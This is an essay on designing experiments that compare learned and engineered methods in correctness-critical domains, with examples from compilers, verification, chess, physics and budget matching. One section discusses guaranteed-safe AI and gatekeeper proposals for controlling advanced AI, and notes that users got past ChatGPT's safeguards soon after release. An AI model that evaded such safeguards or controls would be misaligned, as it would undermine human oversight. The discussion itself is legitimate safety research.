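# Designing experiments that could decide between learned and engineered methods where correctness is critical

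## What is being compared, and what would count as an answer

Engineers can build a decision-making system in two broad ways. They can write out how it should work, in rules, equations or an algorithm, or they can train a model on examples and let the training determine the details. Trained models have outperformed hand-written code at translation, image generation and conversation. People disagree about whether they will also do so where examples are few and one mistake can kill people or cost a great deal of money. Experiments that compare the two approaches could settle much of this disagreement.

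Compilers are a good example of the contrast between learned and engineered methods. A compiler translates a program that people can read into the instructions that a processor runs, and programmers have written compilers by hand since the 1950s. According to NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Says This Once Top Job May Be Dead*, Elon Musk predicted in 2026 that AI would soon produce these instructions directly, and more efficiently than any compiler can. By contrast, *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a previously unseen language and proves, without human hints, that the compiler is correct.

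People disagree about driving in the same way. In *where the bitter lesson ends*, geohot (2024) argued that a self-driving car's code should not refer to traffic cones, since human DNA doesn't and people learn about cones from experience. Engineered automated planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, have a long history. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that such planners can produce plans that are correct by construction, though classical planners work only in a simplified world where every fact is true or false and every action has one certain result. An aircraft collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, could use written rules or a trained network.

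### The terms

A *learned method* is a system whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that training has fitted to data or experience. An example is a language model that translates C code into machine instructions. An *engineered method* is a system whose behaviour comes mainly from rules, equations or algorithms that someone can read and analyse, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The open-source compiler GCC is an example. Both definitions include the word "mainly" because real systems mix the two. For example, a self-driving car may use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and ordinary code to apply the brakes.

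A domain is *correctness-critical* when a single wrong output can do far more harm than many right ones do good. It is *data-scarce* when the examples needed to teach or test the behaviour that matters are few, slow to arrive or expensive to collect. Aircraft collision avoidance is clearly correctness-critical. It is also data-scarce, even though airlines record enormous amounts of uneventful flight, because they record very few near-collisions.

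Correctness can be critical in a task even when training data is plentiful. A compiler for medical devices must be correct, but anyone can generate millions of practice programs for it and run them through an existing compiler to get the answers. A learned compiler's success would therefore be little evidence of how learning copes with scarce data.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. A compiler's specification might require the machine instructions to behave as the source program does on every input. A smaller example, from a reader's comment under Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that a controller never runs motor 1 and motor 2 in opposite directions at the same time. The commenter doubts that anyone could write the specification "this program harms nothing else on the internet", because it would have to cover every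 unknown flaw in every other machine. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification before any proof can begin. Software that meets its specification can still misbehave in ways its designers never thought to rule out.

### Four contenders

In practice, comparing learned and engineered methods involves four kinds of method rather than two, and much confusion comes from crediting one kind with another's results.

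A purely engineered system, such as GCC, contains nothing trained. It fails when its authors made a mistake or did not foresee a case.

Musk has in mind a learned model acting directly, with its output going straight into use. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, tested language models as compilers and found basic ability but low rates of successful compilation. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) lists functional correctness among the main practical obstacles to this approach and says the lack of systematic benchmarks made progress hard to judge. Both papers date from November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

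Another option is a learned model whose outputs must pass a checker, a program that tests each output against a specification and rejects those that fail. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. No person could read that much, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that nobody has to, because Lean's kernel, a small piece of conventional software, verifies each step. The drawback of a checker is that sometimes no output passes. A mathematician can wait when that happens, but Chlipala's *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* gives the example of an aerial vehicle in difficult weather, where failing to reach a decision is already a failure.

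The last kind of system to compare is an engineered one written by a learned model. *AIが“一から”Cコンパイラを作る 16体のClaudeチームが成功* (Raymond, 2026) reports an example, a C compiler written by sixteen Claude agents. This is a success for learning as a way of developing software, but the compiler that translates a user's program is ordinary code, which an engineer can inspect and perhaps prove correct. It therefore doesn't support the forecast that models will make compilers unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the Riemann proof is poor evidence for trusting a model without a checker.

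Methods can therefore be sorted by what computes the answer at the moment of use and what checks that answer before it takes effect. Experimenters have to state which of the four categories they are comparing.

### Three claims that need different tests

People who agree on which methods to compare can still misunderstand each other, because "learning is better" may mean that learned methods perform better now, are improving faster, or will eventually perform better.

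An example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an engineered method errs once in 10,000 cases, however much data anyone collects. A learned method trained on *n* examples errs at the rate

1/√*n* + 1/1,000,000.

The left-hand term shrinks as data accumulate, but the right-hand term is a floor that no amount of data removes. With a million examples, the learned method errs about once in 1,000 cases, ten times as often as the engineered method. The two draw level at a little over 100 million examples, and with 10 billion the learned method errs about once in 91,000 cases, roughly nine times less often than the engineered method. The engineered method is therefore better on present performance and the learned method on the trend, but neither would satisfy regulators who allowed at most one error in 10 million cases. The learned method's floor is ten times that limit,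 so more data would never be enough, and the engineered method as it stands errs about once in 10,000 cases.

Present performance is the easiest to test. Researchers can give both methods the same budget, run them on the same problems and count errors. The result is valid, but the next model or the next version of the engineered system may reverse it.

A claim about a trend needs measurements at several model sizes, because a single measurement can't show a trend. In the compiler study by Zhang and colleagues, success rates were low, but larger models and added reasoning markedly improved the code. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both cite the study without misreading it. Engineered methods have trends too, though these usually depend on engineering effort or computing time. If AI now supplies much of that effort, past trends are a poor guide.

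One system that demonstrably meets the required failure rate shows that its method can meet it, but no finite experiment can show that a method never will. The best available evidence for that negative claim is a failure-rate curve that has flattened well above the target, and even then a new design may start a new curve. Engineered systems can also be supported by a proof, which can cover every input rather than only those tested, provided that its specification and assumptions fit the real world.

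### Why AI safety researchers care

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI under control depend on how this comparison turns out. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to run only as software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a human specification. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. They expect such software "will generally not be neural networks", because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. In the terms above, such software is an engineered system written by a learned model.

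Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, define a broader family called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI can be a neural network as long as its outputs pass the verifier, so much of the family belongs with the checked learned models. They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss problems. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

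The objection is that systems of this kind will lose to ordinary machine learning. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, calls the plan to build verified software instead of generally capable AI "uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds does not expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Where explicit software does perform better, people should use it, but somebody must still deal with the risks in the remaining tasks. The practical worry is that if the safe design is noticeably weaker or more expensive, companies have a reason to deploy the other one.

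Tegmark and Omohundro had already argued that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit" if verified code takes over what a trained neural network does. In their view, neural networks owe their power to the way they learn. A network's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so training can improve it in many small steps, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such gradient to guide it. Once training ends, the network is just one way of organising a computation, and they argue that conventional software could run as efficiently.

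This reply seems right about what is possible, since a trained network is itself a program and nothing in principle stops another program from matching it. But it assumes that someone can turn what the network has learned into readable code without losing what made it good, which critics doubt. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the systems they hope to control, and they are more hopeful about tools that extract algorithms from a trained network. The measured result they cite is that older methods beat neural networks at low-dimensional interpolation (filling in values between known points), a basic task far from those where learning dominates.

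Another defence drops the requirement that the whole deployed system be engineered. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that Sutton's "bitter lesson", the 2019 claim that general methods which exploit growing computation win in the end, counts against hand-coded heuristics but not against learning and search, which would build the models and proofs. Omohundro, commenting on the same post, replies to Hatfield-Dodds that there is no need to eliminate machine learning, because the model can compute in any way if a gatekeeper checks a proof before anything happens. Dalrymple and colleagues add that this approach may be easier, because a readable model of the world may be easier to write than a readable expert, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They say whether it is easier is an empirical question for each domain.

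This defence is stronger but applies to fewer domains. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but does not think it promising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Hatfield-Dodds complains in the comments that advocates retreat to such closed domains when discussing feasibility, then return to advanced AI in general when discussing importance. In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds asks for evidence: "I would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose my bet."

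Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, where such proofs used to take experts years. This weakens the complaint that verification is too expensive, but leaves open whether verified systems can match learned ones at tasks where learned ones currently lead. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme on these methods, describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and focuses the programme on tools and applications, starting with cybersecurity. A fair comparison could take place in applications of that sort.

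### Baselines, test sets and confidence intervals

A reader needs three ideas to judge any such comparison. The first is the *baseline*, the method that a new one is compared with. "Our model cuts errors by half" means little unless the reader knows which method the model was compared with, because an outdated or badly tuned baseline makes almost any new method look good.

The *test set* is the collection of problems on which researchers score the methods. They must not use it to develop either method, because a method tuned to those problems could score well on them and still fail on others. The test set must also resemble the problems the system will handle in use.

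A *confidence interval* shows how much of a result could be due to chance. Imagine that two compilers each translate 1,000 programs, drawn at random from the same source. Compiler A gets 10 wrong and compiler B gets 15 wrong, so A appears better by half a percentage point. A different draw of programs would probably have given different counts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 points in A's favour to 0.5 points in B's, so the test has not shown which is better. (Over many repeated tests, intervals computed this way contain the true difference about 95 times in 100.) With 10,000 programs each and the same error rates, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8 points in A's favour. To show that a method is *no worse* than its rival, experimenters must also decide before the test how large a shortfall they will tolerate.

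Confidence intervals matter most when a test finds no errors. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and say that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is a little generous. If failures are independent, a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that distance without a failure, and one that fails three times as often has a 5% chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, a million miles without a failure therefore rules out only rates above about three per million. Even that bound holds only while road conditions stay as they were during the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

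## The evidence usually offered for each side

People arguing for learned or engineered methods usually cite history, benchmark scores, embarrassing failures and famous proofs rather than direct comparisons. Advocates of learning usually start with a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward).

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective". Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a system only by adding knowledge to it. But over a period slightly longer than a research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

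Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with what they learned from playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features with neural networks. According to Sutton, in all four fields building in researchers' knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and an approach based on search and learning overtook it.

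Sutton's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" and that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". The essay gives no dates, and the physicist Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. It does not discuss rare errors or proofs of correctness. In an interview for IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, Sutton called more computing power helpful but not the central part of intelligence. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "soft" reading is that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is closer to what Sutton wrote and has said since.

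Sutton also divides the two sides differently, counting search as a winner even though people write search algorithms. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, was an engineered system as defined earlier, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. The chess case therefore shows one engineered method beating others. It doesn't show search beating knowledge either, because Deep Blue had plenty of both. According to Nielsen, it examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One rule, about the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture something, was critical in a game against Kasparov.

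DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, so it is much better evidence for learning, although it too chose its moves with a human-written search procedure. Nielsen admits to having no evidence but guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

### What the four cases leave open

Sutton chose his four cases in 2019, knowing how each had turned out. If learned and engineered methods each won half of all such contests, learned methods would win all four of a random sample about 6% of the time, so four wins in such a sample would be fairly impressive. But someone who picks contests by their outcome can find four wins for learned methods even if they usually lose.

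Nielsen gives examples where engineered methods won. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware. Nielsen points out that dismissing these examples as not AI problems defines AI as whatever traditional programming handles badly. Like the examples for the other side, these were chosen with hindsight. They show that counterexamples exist, but nobody knows which side's examples are more typical.

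The result of a comparison can also depend on when it is made. In *The Better Lesson?*, Rieck gives the example of convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision. Yann LeCun described them in 1989, but they beat established vision methods only in 2012, after graphics processors had made them practical to train. A reviewer in the 1980s could have predicted steadily faster computers but not those processors, and would reasonably have judged the networks unscalable. Rieck therefore sees the bitter lesson as one people learn in hindsight. The example also limits what can be concluded when an engineered method wins today, because the learned method may do better once suitable hardware exists.

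Sutton's examples also come from fields that suit learning. A Go program can play as many practice games as its computer has time for, and the rules determine exactly who won. If it blunders, it loses a game, and a speech recogniser that mishears a word usually delays its user by only a few seconds. By contrast, engineers training a system to handle aircraft near-collisions would have to rely on simulation, and the training would be limited by the accuracy of the simulator, which is itself an engineered model.

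Language lies somewhere in between, because people had to write the text that models learn from. ICLR Blogposts quotes Sutton as saying in 2025 that he was unsure whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that Sutton had overlooked human effort in learned methods. Engineers designed convolution so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in an image, which builds in knowledge about images. People also choose the network's structure and label its training data. Brooks concludes that the human effort has moved rather than disappeared, and that a fair comparison would count everything each solution requires. This is a good reason to record labour and energy in an experiment. The hand-designed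 edge detectors still performed worse than those networks, however much of the networks' success came from human design.

Learned methods have often outperformed engineered ones where data and computation are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. This record is some evidence in favor of learning, but it is a much weaker guide for a collision-avoidance system.

### Leaderboards, trends and reports from developers

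A more current argument for learning is that learned models keep topping leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared set of problems. A high score may reflect ability, but also a larger budget, a weak baseline or data leakage, where test problems appear in the training data.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews whether language models can replace specialised models for tables, graphs, time series and other structured data, and checks how well researchers have compared the two. It rests mainly on 43 studies. In 86% of them, the researchers did not report enough to show whether the competing methods had equal budgets. In 88% they did not address leakage, and in 40% only a system's own builders had evaluated it. Leakage may not have occurred in the studies that did not address it, and Rezaee rated the studies alone. Most of the specialised models were also learned,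 so the figures describe the quality of the comparisons rather than the prospects of engineered methods.

Researchers can also credit a real improvement to the wrong component. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited forecasting systems. The stripped-down versions were orders of magnitude smaller than the originals and forecast as well or better.

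ICLR Blogposts raises the related problem that some developers select training data to raise their scores on chosen benchmarks. It also says that OpenAI had access to the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, when it reported results on it. Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better later without such access. A suspect score is poor evidence that a model has an ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks it.

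Scaling trends are harder to dismiss, because they consist of many measurements. Researchers train models of increasing size and plot the loss, a measure of average error. One study that Rezaee cites, of models for tabular data, found that loss fell roughly as *N*^(−0.4), where *N* is the number of parameters. Making such a model ten times larger divides its loss by about 2.5. But a forecast that learning will overtake a rival depends on the gap between them,

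Δ(*N*) = *L*_general(*N*) − *L*_specialised(*N*),

and the rival may be improving too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model's error falls from 10% to 4% while a specialised system's falls from 5% to 1%. The general model has improved enormously and the gap has narrowed from 5 points to 3. Yet the general model used to make twice as many errors as its rival and now makes four times as many. Rezaee searched for studies that scaled a language model and a suitable specialised model together while measuring the gap, and found none.

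Loss is also an average, which can improve while dangerous errors remain. Econlib summarises a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but leaves unpredictable errors, so a system can answer one question well and give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. The model is theoretical, so it shows how the problem could persist but not how common it is.

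Developers' reports can be more informative than a leaderboard because developers can test a system with and without a given component. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training language models to reason, says that a model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure and check its reasoning. A model with a trillion parameters did both without that reward. The engineered component became unnecessary at the larger scale, as Sutton would predict. But the developers tested their own models, and a model that has learned to check its reasoning may still not be right often enough to fly an aircraft.

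Deployment reports omit more information. A company that announces a million drone deliveries without an accident chose the routes and probably grounded the drones in high winds, and remote pilots may have taken over whenever a drone got into trouble. The record shows that the controller, the pilots and the operating rules together work under those conditions. To attribute the safety record to the learned controller, an outsider would need a log of every cancelled flight and human intervention, and results from a rival controller flying the same routes.

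### Failures, proofs and small data

Supporters of engineered methods often begin with examples of models failing. Brooks mentions a self-driving network that read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer (2025) recalls networks trained to detect pneumonia that used text in the background of the images instead of the lungs. The pneumonia example is particularly useful because it identifies a cause that could affect other models trained in the same way.

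Engineered systems can also fail disastrously. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because hand-written guidance code tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. Individual stories like these don't give failure rates, so they can't show which kind of system fails more often, and a newer model may no longer make the mistake described.

Verified systems are stronger evidence. The best-known is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Another is CompCert, a compiler. These systems show that engineers can prove useful, complicated software correct, and no leaderboard win offers comparable assurance. But engineers choose projects that they can specify, so seL4 doesn't show that anyone could write a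 comparable specification for recognising a pedestrian. It was also never compared with a learned system.

Learned methods have also lost many comparisons on small datasets, but it is hard to decide what counts as small. TabPFN, a model for tables of data, learns from a vast number of artificial tables before it sees the user's own. Rezaee reports that it outperforms carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees, which are also learned and are the traditional choice for such data. A hospital with only 200 patient records can use a model that has already learned from a great deal of other data, so an older defeat of a network trained only on 200 records is weak evidence of how a pretrained one would perform.

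*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the bitter lesson holds where conditions are stable and data plentiful, and that simple methods with built-in domain knowledge do better where conditions shift. If so, an experiment that varies only the number of examples would miss what may be the main factor, the stability of the conditions.

The boldest claim on this side is that models *cannot* do something. Such claims have proved unreliable when they were based on the failures of current models, as happened with planning. Even a theorem can mislead, as with a proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that Rezaee discusses. It shows that a single layer of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, can't perform certain compositional tasks unless it is very large. The proof doesn't settle what the language models people use can do, because they have many layers.

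Nielsen wrote that deep learning would not routinely build operating systems for decades, if ever. The C compiler that Claude agents wrote counts against that prediction only if Nielsen was referring to what writes the code rather than to the code itself.

### Symmetry, where both sides have run tests

Some scientists replied to Sutton with a more specific objection. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Engineers can build this symmetry into a network or train the network on rotated copies so that it learns the pattern. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in.

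Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that a few problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the problem's symmetries. His example was lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid of points. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. On that view, it would apply less to much of engineering, where the physics is well understood.

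Work on lattice field theory partly supports the case for engineered methods. *Introduction to Normalizing Flows for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) shows that building in symmetries can make normalizing flow models much simpler. *Non-Perturbative Trivializing Flows for Lattice Gauge Theories* (2024) reports that a method with built-in symmetry outperformed earlier ones in two dimensions, though larger lattices remained a challenge. Simpler models are an advantage, but they don't prove that a much larger model without the symmetry would fail.

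Researchers who predict the forces between atoms have tested that question more directly, with conflicting results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on a dataset of 34 million molecular samples and compared them by computing operations and by hours of processor time. Contrary to what the bitter lesson predicts, error fell faster with computation in networks with more built-in symmetry, so their advantage grew with scale.

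*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) found that with large datasets, networks without built-in rotational symmetry could be faster and more accurate. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, October 2026) extended this to properties with more complicated symmetries. Its network matched or beat released reference models, and larger versions respected the symmetries more closely. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that the remaining symmetry errors in such models are negligible compared with their ordinary errors.

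The choice of network may explain part of the conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network as their example without symmetry because ordinary transformers became unstable when they tried to scale them. Bigi and colleagues used a more sophisticated transformer design. The Bigi and Abbott studies come from the same laboratory, so their results are not independent. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

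Bigi and colleagues also estimate which symmetries a network could learn from transformed copies of its training data. They calculate that about 20,000 copies of each structure would be enough to learn rotational symmetry, which is feasible. The order in which a program lists the atoms shouldn't affect the answer either, but 30 neighbouring atoms can appear in 30! orders, or about 3 × 10³². Training on all of them is impossible, and modern networks almost always have this symmetry built in, including the supposedly unconstrained one. Both camps therefore use learned methods with engineered parts, and disagree about which parts are worth keeping.

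### Recent restatements

Neither side has become more cautious. In November 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* proposed that whenever AI can't do something, the bitter lesson hasn't reached that area yet. The writer admits to exaggerating slightly. Taken literally, the claim is compatible with any result, because any failure of a learned method can be explained as one that learning will later overcome.

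Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, cites experts who have come to doubt them, including Sutton. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls synthetic data "a big mistake". But Sutton's alternative is an agent that never stops learning from its own experience, so this criticism does not support the case for hand-written rules.

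Experts change their minds in the other direction too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term". By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Such changes of mind are weak evidence for either side, because they are mostly reactions to the same public results.

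### The missing experiments

| Evidence | What it shows | Rival explanation | Design that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | Methods that exploit computation overtook hand-built knowledge in some fields | Sutton knew the outcomes, and the fields had cheap data and cheap errors | Choose the problems and scoring dates in advance, include correctness-critical ones, and report every result |
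| Leaderboard wins | A model scored higher on one set of problems | Leakage, a larger budget or a weak baseline | Give both methods equal budgets and tuning, and test them on new problems |
| Scaling trends | A learned method's average error falls as it grows | The rival improves as quickly, or rare errors persist | Scale both methods, plot the gap between them, and measure rare errors separately |
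| Developers' reports | A system works under conditions its developers chose | Easy cases, human rescues or unnoticed errors | Have outsiders run both methods on the same cases and log every intervention |
| Stories of model failures | A particular model can fail in a particular way | The rival fails as often, or a newer model doesn't | Run current versions of both on the same cases and count all failures |
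| Verified systems | Engineers can prove some complex software correct | The task was unusually easy to specify, and no learned method competed | Give a checked learned model the same specification, and count harmful outputs that the specification allows |
| Defeats on small data | A learned method lost with that many examples | It lacked pretraining, or slightly more data would have reversed the result | Plot error against the amount of data, with and without pretraining, and repeat under changed conditions |
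| Claims that models "cannot" do something | Current models failed, or a theorem rules out one design | A later model or another design succeeds | Fix a pass mark and a date in advance, then retest new models on fresh problems |
| Physics problems that seem to need symmetry | Built-in symmetry helped the networks tested | The network without it was too small or badly designed | Scale the best network of each kind on the same data and computation |

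## Giving both methods the same compute, hardware and tuning

One method can perform better in a comparison because the other ran on a slower computer or was poorly tuned. Experimenters can rule this out by listing the resources each method uses and then deciding which of them must be equal.

### What each method costs

Developers of a learned method do most of the work and computing before anyone uses it. They collect or generate data, train the model, and run tuning trials, which repeat the training with different settings to see which work best. Training may be a small part of the total. Optimize Any Topology (OAT), a model that designs stiff structural parts, took 16 days to train on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Generating its training data took another 168 days, according to Yang and Wang (2026) in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology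 Optimization*.

Engineered methods mainly take engineers' time to write and maintain, but they also need tuning, which is easy to overlook. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, long used hand-written rules to evaluate positions, and those rules contained many numbers, such as the value of a queen. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes how its developers tune such numbers. The program plays a short match against itself, with one side using a slightly higher value and the other a slightly lower one. The tuning software then moves the number towards the winner's value and repeats the process thousands of times. The rules still count as engineered, but a fair account of the resources they require includes all those games.

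Experimenters can equalise tuning by giving each team the same number of trials or working hours on the same practice problems. Tuning can decide the result. In machine translation, for example, retuning neural systems for small datasets was enough to overturn an earlier finding against them.

After development comes the cost of each run, in time, hardware and energy. This is the cost that published comparisons usually report.

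### Equal time, equal money or equal quality

With a *matched budget*, experimenters give both methods the same limit on a stated resource and compare the quality of the results. With *matched quality*, they time each method until it reaches the same quality. The choice should depend on the intended use. A collision-avoidance system must decide within a few seconds, using whatever computer fits in the aircraft, so equal time on that computer is the right test. A firm that needs a bracket of a certain stiffness should compare how long each method takes to produce one.

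When methods run on different hardware, giving them equal time can favor one method while giving them equal money favors the other. Suppose a learned method takes 1 second on a processor that rents for $4 an hour, and an engineered method takes 3 seconds on one that rents for 40 cents an hour. The learned method is three times as fast, but each run costs more than three times as much. Researchers face the same choice between equal time and equal money when they compare a language model with a classical planner that costs far less per problem.

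Using identical hardware doesn't always make a comparison fairer, because neural networks benefit greatly from graphics processors and some algorithms don't benefit at all. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) usually prefer to compare both methods on graphics processors, but they accept other hardware combinations in some contexts and ask researchers to justify their choice.

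Even on the same machine, which method ranks higher can depend on what experimenters measure. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm*, trained a small neural network to make one decision inside an engineered method. Buchberger's algorithm (1965) simplifies systems of polynomial equations. It repeatedly takes a pair of polynomials from a queue, combines them so that their leading terms cancel, and simplifies the result. Anything left over is added to the system and forms new pairs.

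The order of the pairs doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct, but it can change the running time by orders of magnitude. Programmers usually pick the next pair with a quick rule, such as the "normal" rule, which picks the pair whose leading terms have the smallest least common multiple. The new network instead scores each pair using 17 statistics of the combined polynomial, such as its number of terms. Shafiq and colleagues also retrained Peifer's older network, which uses only the first three terms of each polynomial.

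They tested every strategy on 2,000 new random systems from each of five families. They measured the time taken and the work done, counted as pairs processed plus polynomial additions.

| Variables, highest degree, polynomials | Average work, normal rule | Average work, new network | Total seconds, normal rule | Total seconds, Peifer's network | Total seconds, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
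| 3, 5, 10 | 61 | 49 | 2.09 | 2.53 | 3.09 |
| 3, 10, 3 | 196 | 220 | 18.74 | 28.00 | 28.58 |
| 3, 10, 10 | 278 | 148 | 12.56 | 8.27 | 10.05 |
| 3, 15, 10 | 1,176 | 642 | 97.05 | 62.23 | 61.18 |
| 4, 5, 10 | 157 | 107 | 6.09 | 6.04 | 7.16 |

The new network did less work than the normal rule on four of the five families but was faster on only two. Calculating the statistics and running the network takes time, and on easy problems this outweighs the work saved. On the family with the highest degree, where a bad choice wastes the most time, the network saved more than a third of the time. None of these times include training.

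A time limit is also useless unless it is enforced. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited a comparison that had favored their own program, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good machine-learning model. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, Orcetra had come first on 57% of 513 datasets against two established rivals. But it checked the time only before it began training each candidate model and never interrupted training, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 and 70 for its rivals.

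Orcetra had also used test-set scores to choose its best model. Zhang and Zhao fixed that mistake, enforced the time limit from outside the program, and gave all three programs an equal share of the machine. On the datasets they reran, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Misuse of the test set accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. All three programs choose among learned models, so this is not evidence about engineered methods, but unequal computing time could spoil any timed comparison.

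### How a 134-fold speed-up became 3.5-fold

Yang and Wang measured how much such choices matter in topology optimization, which decides where to put material in a part to make it as stiff as possible for the amount used. The classical method starts with a rough layout, calculates how the part bends under load, shifts material to where it adds the most stiffness, and repeats. OAT is a diffusion model, which produces a layout by gradually refining random noise.

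The published times imply that OAT is 134 times faster than classical code on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. When Yang and Wang ran both released programs on one workstation, the speed-up fell to 78.6. They then replaced the classical code's solver for the bending equations with an efficient version for graphics processors, keeping the same algorithm and its 150 rounds of improvement. Every component of that version had been public before OAT. The classical code took 8.76 seconds and OAT took 0.47, a speed-up of 18.6. Finally, they counted only the time the classical code needed to match the quality of OAT's design, and the speed-up fell to 3.47.

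The changes multiply together:

134 × 0.587 × 0.237 × 0.187 ≈ 3.5.

Moving to one machine reduced the speed-up least. The efficient solver divided it by about four, and matching quality divided it by about five.

The final figure favours the classical code, because Yang and Wang chose its stopping point after scoring the designs. They ran the code for various numbers of rounds and used the time of the shortest run that matched OAT. An engineer using the code would not know when to stop, and checking the design during the run would take extra time. Yang and Wang also built the classical code for that particular graphics processor, but ran OAT on one design at a time, without the batching that OAT's own script uses.

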